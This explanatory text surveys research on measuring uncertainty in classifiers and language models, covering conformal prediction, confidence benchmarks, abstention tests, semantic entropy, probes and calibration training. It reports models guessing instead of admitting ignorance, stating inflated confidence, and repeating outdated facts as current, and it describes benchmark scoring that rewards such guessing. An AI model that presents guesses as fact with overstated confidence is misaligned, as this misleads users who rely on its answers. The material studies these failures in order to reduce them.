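Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels instead of a single answer, and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. A set with several labels is a visible sign of doubt. In the standard procedure, which Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, describe, engineers take $n$ labelled examples that the model hasn't trained on. They give each example a score $E_i$ that is high when the model finds the right label unlikely, such as one minus that label's probability. If the acceptable error rate is $\alpha$, the threshold and the set of labels are

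$$\hat q = \text{the } \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil\text{-th smallest of } E_1, \dots, E_n \qquad\qquad C(x) = \{\,y : E(x,y) \le \hat q\,\}$$

With 99 examples and an acceptable error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.8, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 20%. A rash with probabilities of 97%, 2% and 1% gets one label, and a rash with 45%, 30% and 25% gets all three.

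The prediction sets will contain the right label at least 90% of the time on average, however bad the model is. This guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the new input and the labelled examples could swap places without changing the probabilities. If the labelled examples come from one hospital and the new images from another, the guarantee no longer applies. A confident error also produces a set with only one label, which looks the same as a confident correct answer. If a patient has scabies but the model's only labels are shingles, hives and cellulitis, no set can contain the right label.

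Labelled examples from the new setting restore the average guarantee, but a method can meet that guarantee and still fail on every unfamiliar case. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that has memorised 90% of the cases it will be given and has learned nothing about the rest. Its prediction sets could contain the right label for every memorised case and for none of the others, and still meet the 90% target.

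The proposed remedy uses some of the new labels to train a second model, the audit model, to predict whether the original classifier is right. The audit model can use the input, the classifier's confidence, and the input's distance from the training data. Suppose the classifier gives "tumour" a probability of 99%, but the audit model gives that answer only a 60% chance of being right. If the only possible labels are "tumour" and "no tumour", the method replaces the original probabilities with 60% and 40%. The engineers then use the remaining new labels to set the conformal threshold.

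Zhou and colleagues tested this on Camelyon17 with a classifier trained on tissue images from one hospital. In the new setting, 10% of the images came from a second hospital. With 200 to 2,000 new labels, ordinary conformal prediction met its 90% coverage target overall but fell well short on images where the classifier was unreliable. The audit model improved coverage on those images without making the prediction sets much larger. Retraining the classifier on the same labels produced larger sets, which didn't distinguish reliable cases from unreliable ones.

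A second version of the method sets thresholds for groups that the audit model considers reliable or unreliable. Its guarantee for the group that is truly unreliable falls short of the target by at most

$$\frac{(1+\alpha)\times\text{share of all inputs that the audit model puts in the wrong group}}{\text{share of all inputs that are truly unreliable}}$$

Suppose the target is 90%, 10% of inputs are truly unreliable, and the audit model puts 1% of all inputs in the wrong group. The guarantee for unreliable inputs then falls by 11 percentage points, to 79%. Small mistakes by the audit model lower this guarantee more when the unreliable group is smaller.

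An audit can miss rare problems because it relies on a labelled sample. If the second hospital had supplied 0.1% of the images instead of 10%, most samples of 200 would have contained none of that hospital's images.

### False alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare

Rarity also limits what a good detector can do. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the familiar ones. It raises 95 true alarms and 495 false ones, so only 16% of its alarms are correct. If $r$ is the share of inputs that are unfamiliar, the general formula is

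$$\text{share of alarms that are correct} = \frac{r \times \text{detection rate}}{r \times \text{detection rate} + (1-r) \times \text{false alarm rate}}$$

For half the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 1% without the detector catching fewer unfamiliar inputs. Most detectors can't do that on difficult images. Suppose the 100 unfamiliar inputs were as hard as the images in Rozumnyi and colleagues' test. At a 5% false alarm rate, the best combination of classifier and score in that test would catch only about 36 of them, and only 7% of its alarms would be correct.

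Some of the 495 false alarms could still be useful, because the classifier may have mislabelled those familiar inputs. If the detector flagged familiar inputs at random and the classifier were 96% accurate on them, the classifier would have mislabelled about 20 of the 495. A score that also tended to rate mislabelled inputs as less familiar than correctly labelled ones would catch more of the classifier's mistakes at the same false alarm rate.

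## Tests of whether language models say they do not know

An image classifier needs a separate score to flag an unfamiliar input, but a language model can write that it doesn't know, or state a probability that its answer is right. Some models released in 2026 decline to answer far more readily than those released in 2025. However, models give better warnings when a question is obviously unanswerable than when it looks ordinary but they lack the answer.

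### What counts as unfamiliar to a language model

Su and colleagues could test a classifier on unfamiliar bears because they chose its training images and left those bears out. Outsiders can't do this with a commercial language model, because developers train it on much of the public web and rarely publish a full list of sources. Even a full list wouldn't show which facts are unfamiliar to the model. The exact wording of a question can be new while its answer appears in thousands of documents, and a model may fail to learn a fact that appears in only one.

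Researchers use questions about obscure facts as one stand-in for out-of-distribution questions. These facts probably appeared rarely, if at all, in the model's training data, like the rare European road sign in Hodge and colleagues' example. But a wrong answer might also come from mixing up two well-documented facts, so these tests measure a mix of unfamiliarity and difficulty.

Another test uses unknowable questions, such as what colour a particular kiosk in Madrid was on a particular day. The answer is almost certainly missing from the training data, but the wording makes that obvious, so this kind of unfamiliarity is easy to recognise. Researchers also invent new task formats to see whether a model's confidence still makes sense on a kind of question it hasn't practised, though the knowledge needed may be familiar.

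Events after the end of training are the cleanest test of shift, because the model can't have seen them. The large tests include few such events. In AA-Omniscience, a 2025 test of factual recall, fewer than 2% of the questions concern facts that first became public in 2025.

### Confidence that responds too little to difficulty

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 by asking them to answer questions and state how likely each answer was to be right. Their stated confidence averaged 88%, while their accuracy averaged 79%. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance test, where accuracy was 58.6%, but most were underconfident on easier science questions.

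Logic puzzles and science questions differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers built LifeEval, a test that varies only difficulty. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability.

When the guess had to be within one year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, but their actual chance of success was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, their stated confidence averaged 80.5% and their actual chance was 92.0%. The chance of success rose by 82 percentage points between the hardest and easiest versions, but stated confidence rose by only 46. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect.

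Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before a final answer, did much better than ordinary chat models:

| LifeEval result | Five reasoning models | Six chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Actual chance of success | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation between stated and actual chance | 0.94 | 0.48 |

Both groups guessed ages about equally well, and both scored close to the best possible 56.8%. The reasoning models' advantage came almost entirely from better estimates of their odds of being right.

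Michael and colleagues also calculated how fast overconfidence grew with difficulty. A value of 0 means confidence falls in step with the chance of success, and 1 means it doesn't fall at all. Claude Haiku 3, a small chat model from 2024, scored 0.996, so its confidence stayed near 80% regardless of difficulty. The chat model DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.782 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.053. These two models are the closest to a controlled comparison, because DeepSeek built both from the same base model. The chat and reasoning groups are otherwise poorly matched, because the chat group includes several older or smaller models.

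LifeEval uses a new format but is mainly a test of difficulty. The models may well have seen the life tables in training, and the difficulty is clear from the question, since a one-year range is narrower than a 20-year one.

Michael and colleagues also excluded 54 replies in which a model hedged with words such as "maybe", which were some of the most relevant evidence, because they had no rule for scoring such replies. They then kept only the questions that every model had answered in a usable form, which left 86 of the 230 logic puzzles. The published results therefore show little about how often the models expressed doubt in words when nobody had asked for a number.

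### Scoring a stated probability

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 multiple-choice questions that they keep private, so that no developer can train on them. A quarter of the questions are unknowable. The rest involve mental pictures of moving objects, precise arithmetic, or exact words from well-known books, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel. Each question has four options, and the model must give an answer and a probability from 0 to 100.

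Their main measure is the Brier score. If $p_i$ is the stated probability for answer $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, then

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. A model that states 90% scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Exaggeration doesn't pay, as the expected score shows. If the true chance of being right is $q$, then stating $p$ gives

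$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The first term is zero only when $p = q$. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on some kind of question. Its expected score is 0.24 if it states 60% confidence and 0.33 if it states 90%.

The second term depends on how much the model knows, so a good Brier score isn't proof of good calibration. One way to separate the two is to ask what a model would have scored by repeating its own average accuracy as its confidence in every answer. With accuracy $A$, that score is $A(1-A)$. Adding it to the published results gives:

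| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score from repeating average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| One human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the best score. Gemini's score owed more to correct answers, and Claude's to identifying which of its answers were likely to be wrong. By this measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated confidence was no more useful than assigning 69% to every answer, and Flash-Lite's was much worse than a constant confidence level. The human was best at judging individual answers, but this was one volunteer with internet access and one minute per question.

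ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses at random and honestly states 25%. The comparison is harsher than it sounds. A model that is right half the time and honestly states 50% expects a score of 0.25, which is also "worse than random", although it knows more than the guesser.

The models were cautious on unknowable questions. The stronger ones mostly stated 25% confidence and were right more often than that, perhaps because some kiosk colours are more likely than others. Even Flash-Lite was slightly underconfident on these questions, though it was severely overconfident about moving objects and words from books. A question about a famous book looks answerable, and its wording gives no sign that the model may be unable to recall the word. The prompt may also have encouraged caution by telling models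 that 25 means a random guess.

Evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at its low reasoning setting to 0.117 at the standard one, but was slightly worse, at 0.121, at the high one. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also cite an earlier test, AbstentionBench, in which training models to reason made them worse at declining unanswerable questions. Estimating the odds on a question and refusing to answer it may be separate skills.

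### Declining to answer

Few users ask a chatbot for a probability, so in ordinary use its clearest sign of doubt is declining to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. Each question asks for a short, exact fact, such as the county that contained a farm in a 1963 Arkansas court case. The models had no search tools and were told that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer. Another language model graded each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

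If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of replies in those four groups, the two main measures are

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a} \qquad\qquad \text{net score} = 100 \times \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

"Hallucination" is the field's usual word for a false statement that a model presents as fact. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model failed to answer correctly, including those it declined or answered only in part. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30, its hallucination rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%, and its net score is 60 minus 10, or 50.

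Artificial Analysis, the company behind the test, now uses a revised set of 3,000 private questions, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*. On 1 November 2026, the leaderboard in its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* had Claude Fable 5.1 first for accuracy, at 68%. The model's net score of 46 implies that about 22% of its answers were wrong, for a hallucination rate of roughly 69%, so it often guessed when it did not know. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, but its net score was outside the top three, so it must have answered less than half the questions correctly.

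The published figures also allow a rough breakdown of each model's replies. The last column gives the chance that an answer is wrong, leaving out partly correct ones:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Wrong share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *2025 questions* | | | | | |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | 56% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% | 46% |
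| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | 58% |
| *2026 questions* | | | | | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 7% |

A low hallucination rate doesn't make a model's answers trustworthy. Claude 4.5 Haiku's rate was less than a third of GPT-5's, yet more than half of the answers each model gave were wrong. Haiku declined so many questions because it could answer so few correctly, and it still attempted many that it should have declined. A Haiku user would have received fewer wrong answers than a GPT-5 user, but would have had no more reason to believe any particular answer. Fable 5.1 had a high hallucination rate, but its answers were more reliable than those of any 2025 model in the table.

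Gemini 4 Carbon is the strongest evidence so far that a model can give a usable warning. It gave no full answer to over a third of the questions, and only about one in 14 of the answers it did give was wrong. The best net score rose from 4.8 at the test's launch in November 2025 to Carbon's 54 a year later. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that models score about 2 points lower on the revised set of questions, so easier questions can't explain the gain.

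These error rates don't carry over to everyday questions. Jackson and colleagues tested candidate questions on current models and used the results to keep the set difficult, which exaggerates how often models lack an answer. The instructions also asked for only the answer, so a model could answer or decline but had little room to hedge. A chatbot with a search tool could look up many of these facts.

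### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame much of this guessing on how developers test their models. Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses will sometimes be right, so it outscores an otherwise identical model that admits ignorance, and developers who train for high scores end up with models that guess.

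The remedy they propose is to deduct points for errors and tell the model how many. If a wrong answer costs $k$ points and the chance of being right is $p$, the expected gain from answering is

$$p - k(1-p)$$

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer, deducts $k$ points for a wrong one, and gives zero for declining. Answering then raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being correct, $p$, is above $k/(1+k)$. With no penalty, any chance above zero is enough. A penalty of 1 point sets the threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 3 points sets it at 75%. If a model has a 20% chance of being correct on each of ten questions, guessing on all of them earns 2 points on average with no penalty, but loses 22 with a 3-point penalty.

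Penalizing wrong answers can reverse a ranking. On accuracy alone, Fable 5.1 leads Gemini 4 Carbon by 68 to 59. With the net score's 1-point penalty for each error, Carbon leads by 54 to 46, and with a 3-point penalty it would lead by about 45 to 2. Fable comes out ahead only if the penalty is less than about half a point, which is plausible for someone brainstorming but not for someone checking a drug dose. The comparison is slightly unfair to Fable, which might have declined to answer more often if the instructions had specified a penalty.

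Artificial Analysis has built a mild penalty for wrong answers into its widely followed Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests. Version 5, from October 2026, gives 10% of the weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to a low hallucination rate. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, gets 50 wrong and declines 350. It would receive 10.4 of the 15 points available. If it guessed on 100 of the questions it had declined and got half of them right, its total would fall to 10.1. But the index also includes HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard academic questions that penalizes a wrong answer no more than a refusal, so guessing can still raise a model's score on that test.

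Several findings fit the incentive argument. Only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025 gave more right answers than wrong ones, even though the models had been told to admit ignorance. If training rewards guessing, a sentence in a prompt is unlikely to undo the habit. The low hallucination rates of Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon also show that language models can avoid guessing, as Kalai and colleagues had maintained. But no public evidence establishes that Google achieved these rates by changing how it scored answers in training.

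Differences between models are harder to explain. Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 competed on much the same accuracy-based benchmarks, but their hallucination rates were 26% and 81%. According to leaderboard figures copied in *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), on the personal blog arrowtsx.dev, rates in June 2026 still ranged from 28% for GLM-5.2 to 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Public scoreboards can't be the whole cause if developers facing the same ones produce such different models. Model size doesn't explain the differences either, since Jackson and colleagues found that larger models knew more facts but didn't consistently guess less.

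Michael and colleagues suggest another cause. Developers commonly refine models using people's ratings of their replies, and if people prefer assured answers, this training rewards assurance. That could explain why models overstate their confidence on hard questions. The benchmark argument doesn't explain this, because a test that counts only right answers rewards guessing but doesn't reward attaching an inflated probability to the guess. Training the same model under two scoring rules and comparing how often each version declines unfamiliar questions would test both explanations more fairly than comparing finished products.

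Penalties also work only if the model's confidence is roughly accurate. On the hardest LifeEval questions, the models' stated chance of success averaged 34%, but the true figure was about 10%. If each error deducted half a point, answering would raise the expected score only when the chance of success was above 33%. A model that relied on its average estimate would therefore answer for a small expected gain, but would actually lose about 0.36 points per question.

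### Answers that have gone out of date

A model can be confidently wrong because its answer used to be right. If a government changes its voter ID rules after training ends, the training data will contain plenty of evidence for the old rules and none for the new ones, so a penalty for guessing does not discourage the outdated answer.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, looked at errors of this kind in October 2026 in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Its staff put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and marked repeated answers by hand. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the central falsehoods behind the most sensitive topics. But the chatbots sometimes gave outdated figures or policies as current, and several presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

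Twenty-two questions are far too few to estimate how common such errors are, and the staff chose topics where a mistake would matter. The results are still evidence that the errors occur in products people use. The errors about the parts of the United Kingdom did not involve new events. How the rules differ from one part to another is public information, and the chatbots left out a caveat that an accurate answer needed.

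## Doubt measured from repeated answers and internal states

A language model may state 95% confidence in an answer and then give a different answer when asked again. Researchers look for signs of doubt in this variation and in the numbers the model computes before it writes anything. Both can give a better warning than the model's stated confidence, but they work poorly when the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

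### Asking the same question several times

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so one question can produce several answers. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses this variation to detect confabulations, its term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct answer, the mutant protein KRAS G12C, and sometimes gave KRAS G12D, a different mutant.

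Their method, semantic entropy, starts by asking the model the same question ten times. A second language model then groups the answers by meaning, putting two together if each implies the other. "Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" would count as the same answer to a question about the capital of France. The last step measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups. If $p_g$ is the share of answers in group $g$, then

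$$\text{semantic entropy} = -\sum_g p_g \log_2 p_g$$

This is the simpler of two versions. The other weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, and the two perform about equally well.

Suppose six of the ten answers name KRAS G12C, three name KRAS G12D and one names a different protein. The semantic entropy is 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 1.3 bits. Full agreement would give 0 bits, and ten answers with different meanings would give 3.3 bits. An engineer could make the system abstain whenever the entropy exceeds 1 bit. Without the grouping step, ten answers that differed only in wording would also score 3.3 bits.

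Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models from 2023 on five sets of questions, without background passages that would have made the answers easy to find. Semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.79. Asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.70, and entropy calculated without regard to meaning scored 0.69. A predictor trained on examples of right and wrong answers also scored 0.69, and did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. Semantic entropy needs no such examples, which is an advantage on unfamiliar questions.

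The method can still raise false alarms. When the question was when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave the full date and others only the year, so the method counted them as different and flagged a correct answer. It also needs ten extra answers to every question, so running it on everything a chatbot writes takes a lot of computation.

### When every answer is the same

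Now suppose all ten answers name KRAS G12D. They form a single group with a share of 1, so the semantic entropy is zero, as it would be if all ten were right. *Semantic Energy* (2025) describes the same failure with five samples. Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't cover such errors. In the University of Oxford (2024) announcement of the work, Farquhar called confident, systematic failures the most dangerous kind.

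Outdated facts are a likely source of these errors. For example, a model that learned the old voter ID rules could repeat them in ten out of ten answers.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models repeat the same wrong answer, counting an error as self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the original. On science and trivia questions, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller models did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Repeated sampling therefore catches a smaller share of errors as models grow.

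Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy detected errors that varied between samples with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. For self-consistent errors, the AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54, mostly worse than chance. This is partly because the researchers selected these errors for agreement between samples. Samples for right answers sometimes varied a little, so the errors could look more certain than the right answers.

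### Probes and steering

A model's internal activity might contain a sign of doubt that its answers don't show. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a small separate model, often a weighted sum, that researchers train to predict something from those numbers, such as whether the answer will be right. If the probe works on new questions, the hidden state contains that information, even if the information doesn't affect what the model writes.

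Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained two probes on each of three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The first predicted how often the model would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts, and the second predicted the confidence it would state. In one, Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy across new questions, and the second explained up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

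Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states. The cosine of the angle between two directions measures how closely they align, from 1 if they coincide, through 0 if they are at right angles, to −1 if they are opposite. The cosine between the accuracy and confidence directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer. In a further comparison with ten directions for each property, the two sets were almost as far apart as randomly chosen ones.

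In a simplified example, a hidden state has only two numbers. The first rises with the chance that the answer is right, and the second with the confidence the model will state. If a question produces 0.2 and 0.9, the model will probably answer wrongly and state high confidence. A probe could read the 0.2, but a user would see only the stated confidence.

Steering changes the second number directly. Miao and Ungar asked the same questions under 11 sets of instructions, which pushed the model towards anything from very low to very high confidence. They subtracted the average hidden state for low ratings from the average for high ones, which gave a steering vector $v$. Adding a multiple of it to the hidden state $h$ while the model writes its rating,

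$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

raises the stated confidence if $\alpha$ is positive and lowers it if $\alpha$ is negative. For each question, the researchers used the first probe to estimate the chance of a right answer, then chose the $\alpha$ that should bring the stated confidence to that level. On mathematics problems, this cut the ECE from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral-7B, from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B.

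Miao and Ungar conclude that the models are overconfident because they fail to read out information they already contain. The results support this for familiar kinds of problem. But the steering vector can only move the confidence rating, and the probe has to supply the right target. A vector taken from mathematics problems also shifted confidence on trivia and general knowledge, but this does not show that the probe would supply the right target there. If the probe is reliable, a developer could skip the steering and display the probe's estimate.

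Miao and Ungar also report a related measure of the two directions, which changed with the prompt. When the prompt asked only for a rating, the directions were weakly aligned, with a cosine of up to 0.26. When it asked for a rating and a solution together, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. They call this "reasoning contamination", but their combined prompt asks for the rating before the solution, and they took the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The request for a solution may have affected the cosine, but the model's later reasoning could not have.

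### A refusal circuit that a familiar name can switch off

Probes show that a hidden state contains information about accuracy, but they don't show how a model comes to answer or decline. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced part of that process in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million features, components that tend to respond to recognisable concepts, and followed how the features affected one another. They then checked their findings by changing the corresponding activity in the real model.

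When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it couldn't find a sports figure of that name. A group of "can't answer" features produced this reply. These features seem to be on by default whenever a user asks the assistant something, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model replied "Basketball".

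The researchers tested this explanation by intervening in both cases. Artificially activating the "known answer" features in the Batkin question made the model name seemingly random sports, including chess. Suppressing them in the Jordan question sometimes made it answer with words such as "Hypothetical" instead of a sport.

This design can fail when a name is familiar but the particular fact is missing. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. For Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the paper's authors, the model declined without any intervention.

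This would help explain why models decline obviously unanswerable questions more readily than ordinary-looking ones. In these examples, the circuit responds to whether the subject is familiar, which only roughly indicates whether the model can answer.

The evidence comes from a handful of prompts in one model, and Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. Some interventions also failed. For example, activating the "unfamiliar name" features didn't make the model decline the Jordan question. Most effects required changes much larger than the features' normal activity. The circuit is probably real, but it only partly determines whether the model answers.

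### Probes on unfamiliar questions

A probe can warn about unfamiliar questions only if it works on questions unlike those it was trained on. To test whether probes do this, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 of them in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*. They scored each probe by how much the remaining answers improve as the least certain ones are removed, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the best possible ordering.

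On short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a simple probe on a middle layer scored 0.63 when its training questions came from the same dataset as the test, and between 0.26 and 0.46 when they came from other datasets. The probability the model assigned to its own answer, which requires no training, scored 0.57. Only one of the more elaborate methods scored higher than that on datasets it was not trained on, at 0.59.

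On longer answers, the simple probe fell from 0.32 to between 0.03 and 0.12, and the answer's probability was no better than chance. The size of the drop depends partly on the grading method. When a language model graded the answers, the same probe retained 0.45 on short answers under the largest shift, compared with 0.32 under the main method.

The hidden state still seems to contain information about correctness on unfamiliar questions. Stacey and colleagues found that probes trained on those questions could still work well, so the way the hidden state encodes correctness changes. Similarly, the image detectors needed labelled examples of the unfamiliar class to find the useful directions.

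Earlier studies disagree about how well probes transfer. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained on simple true or false statements worked well on question answering. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) cites several failures, including one where adding negations to the statements reduced a probe's accuracy by about 20%. Stacey and colleagues found that no two of the studies they reviewed used the same combination of unfamiliar datasets, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Transfer also depends on how the inputs change. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that probes for medical questions largely kept working when the style of language changed, but failed when the questions came from a different exam.

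A model may not have a single internal level of confidence to measure. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, found that confidence measures based on hidden states, word probabilities and repeated sampling gave substantially different results for the same reasoning traces.

### What models learn when they predict their own accuracy

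Researchers can train a model to predict whether it will be right, instead of probing it after training. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, did this with ten small open models, using multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. The models predicted their accuracy before answering, and were tested on topics absent from the training questions.

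Before this training, stated confidence was almost uncorrelated with accuracy (0.04). Afterwards the correlation was 0.73. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of the training, because the first figure comes from numbers the models wrote and the second from a probe trained along with the model. But the improvement was large and appeared in every model and dataset, so the different measures probably don't explain all of it.

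Yax and colleagues then asked what the trained confidence was measuring. They defined accuracy on a question as the probability the model gives to the correct option. They also calculated output consistency, which is high when the model puts most of its probability on one option, right or wrong. If $H$ is the entropy of the probabilities and there are $M$ options, then

$$\text{output consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

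Suppose a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three. Its accuracy is 0.01, but its consistency is 0.88. If it gave 97% to the right option instead, its accuracy would be 0.97 and its consistency would still be 0.88.

For one model trained and tested on arithmetic, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). For the same model trained and tested on medicine, confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Its predicted accuracy on the medical questions never fell below 25%, the level of random guessing, even on the many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option.

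The likely explanation is how close the test questions were to the training data. The arithmetic test differed from the training data mainly in difficulty, while the medical test covered different specialties. When the researchers tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, the models' confidence began to follow consistency. Across 38,581 test questions, the farther a question was from the training data, the more confidence tended to reflect consistency instead of accuracy.

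Training therefore seems to teach two things. The first is which kinds of question the model gets right, which helps predict its accuracy on similar questions but not on new subjects. The second is how to gauge how concentrated the model's own answer is, which works for any question and so carries over to new subjects. Like semantic entropy, though, this second signal can miss a falsehood that the training data repeated often enough, because the model's answer can then be as concentrated as it would be for a fact.

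The training is still useful. A correlation of 0.81 with accuracy on new medical specialties is strong, because a competent model's consistent answers are usually right. The training fails mostly on the errors that nothing else in the model's behaviour reveals.

### Calibration training outside its own subject

Other methods train a model to write a well-calibrated confidence next to its answer. One approach is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many responses and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. A common reward gives one point for a right answer and subtracts the squared error used in the Brier score:

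$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

where $c$ is the stated confidence and $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer therefore costs less if the model states low confidence.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, point out that this can reward only the confidence levels a model produces. The three models they examined gave confidence ratings below 50% in fewer than one in 20 responses, so training had few low ratings to reinforce. Their remedy, CalibSFT, first trains the model on examples that cover the whole range of confidence. The target confidence for each example is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the result of that response, counted as 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If the model solves a problem in 40% of attempts, a right response gets a target of 70% and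 a wrong one gets 20%.

They tested the method on 16 benchmarks. All the calibration training used mathematics, and eight of the benchmarks were also mathematics. The other eight, which covered trivia, reading comprehension and general reasoning, were outside the training subject. The results for Qwen3-8B, including a reinforcement learning method called RLCR that uses the reward above, were:

| | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, other subjects | ECE, other subjects |
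|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.719 | 0.344 | 0.657 | 0.469 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.799 | 0.142 | 0.612 | 0.255 |
| RLCR only | 0.824 | 0.145 | 0.694 | 0.312 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.863 | 0.086 | 0.713 | 0.182 |

On subjects other than mathematics, CalibSFT alone nearly halved the ECE but made confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Adding reinforcement learning fixed the separation problem, and accuracy stayed about the same as the original model's. But AUROC rose by only 0.056 on these subjects, compared with 0.144 on mathematics.

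The gains outside mathematics are real but much smaller. Those subjects were also new only to the calibration training, since Qwen3-8B's original training probably included plenty of trivia. The averages also don't separate errors the model repeats from errors that vary between answers. The calibration training does include problems the model always gets wrong, with a target of zero, but the results from Yax and colleagues give reason to doubt that this part of the training carries over to other subjects.

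### Checking one model with another

Tan and colleagues found that probes can detect some self-consistent errors. They trained each probe to separate right answers from one kind of error, then tested it on the same dataset or a different one. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four models and two datasets:

| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
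| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe, same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe, different dataset | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probes on two models, same dataset | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

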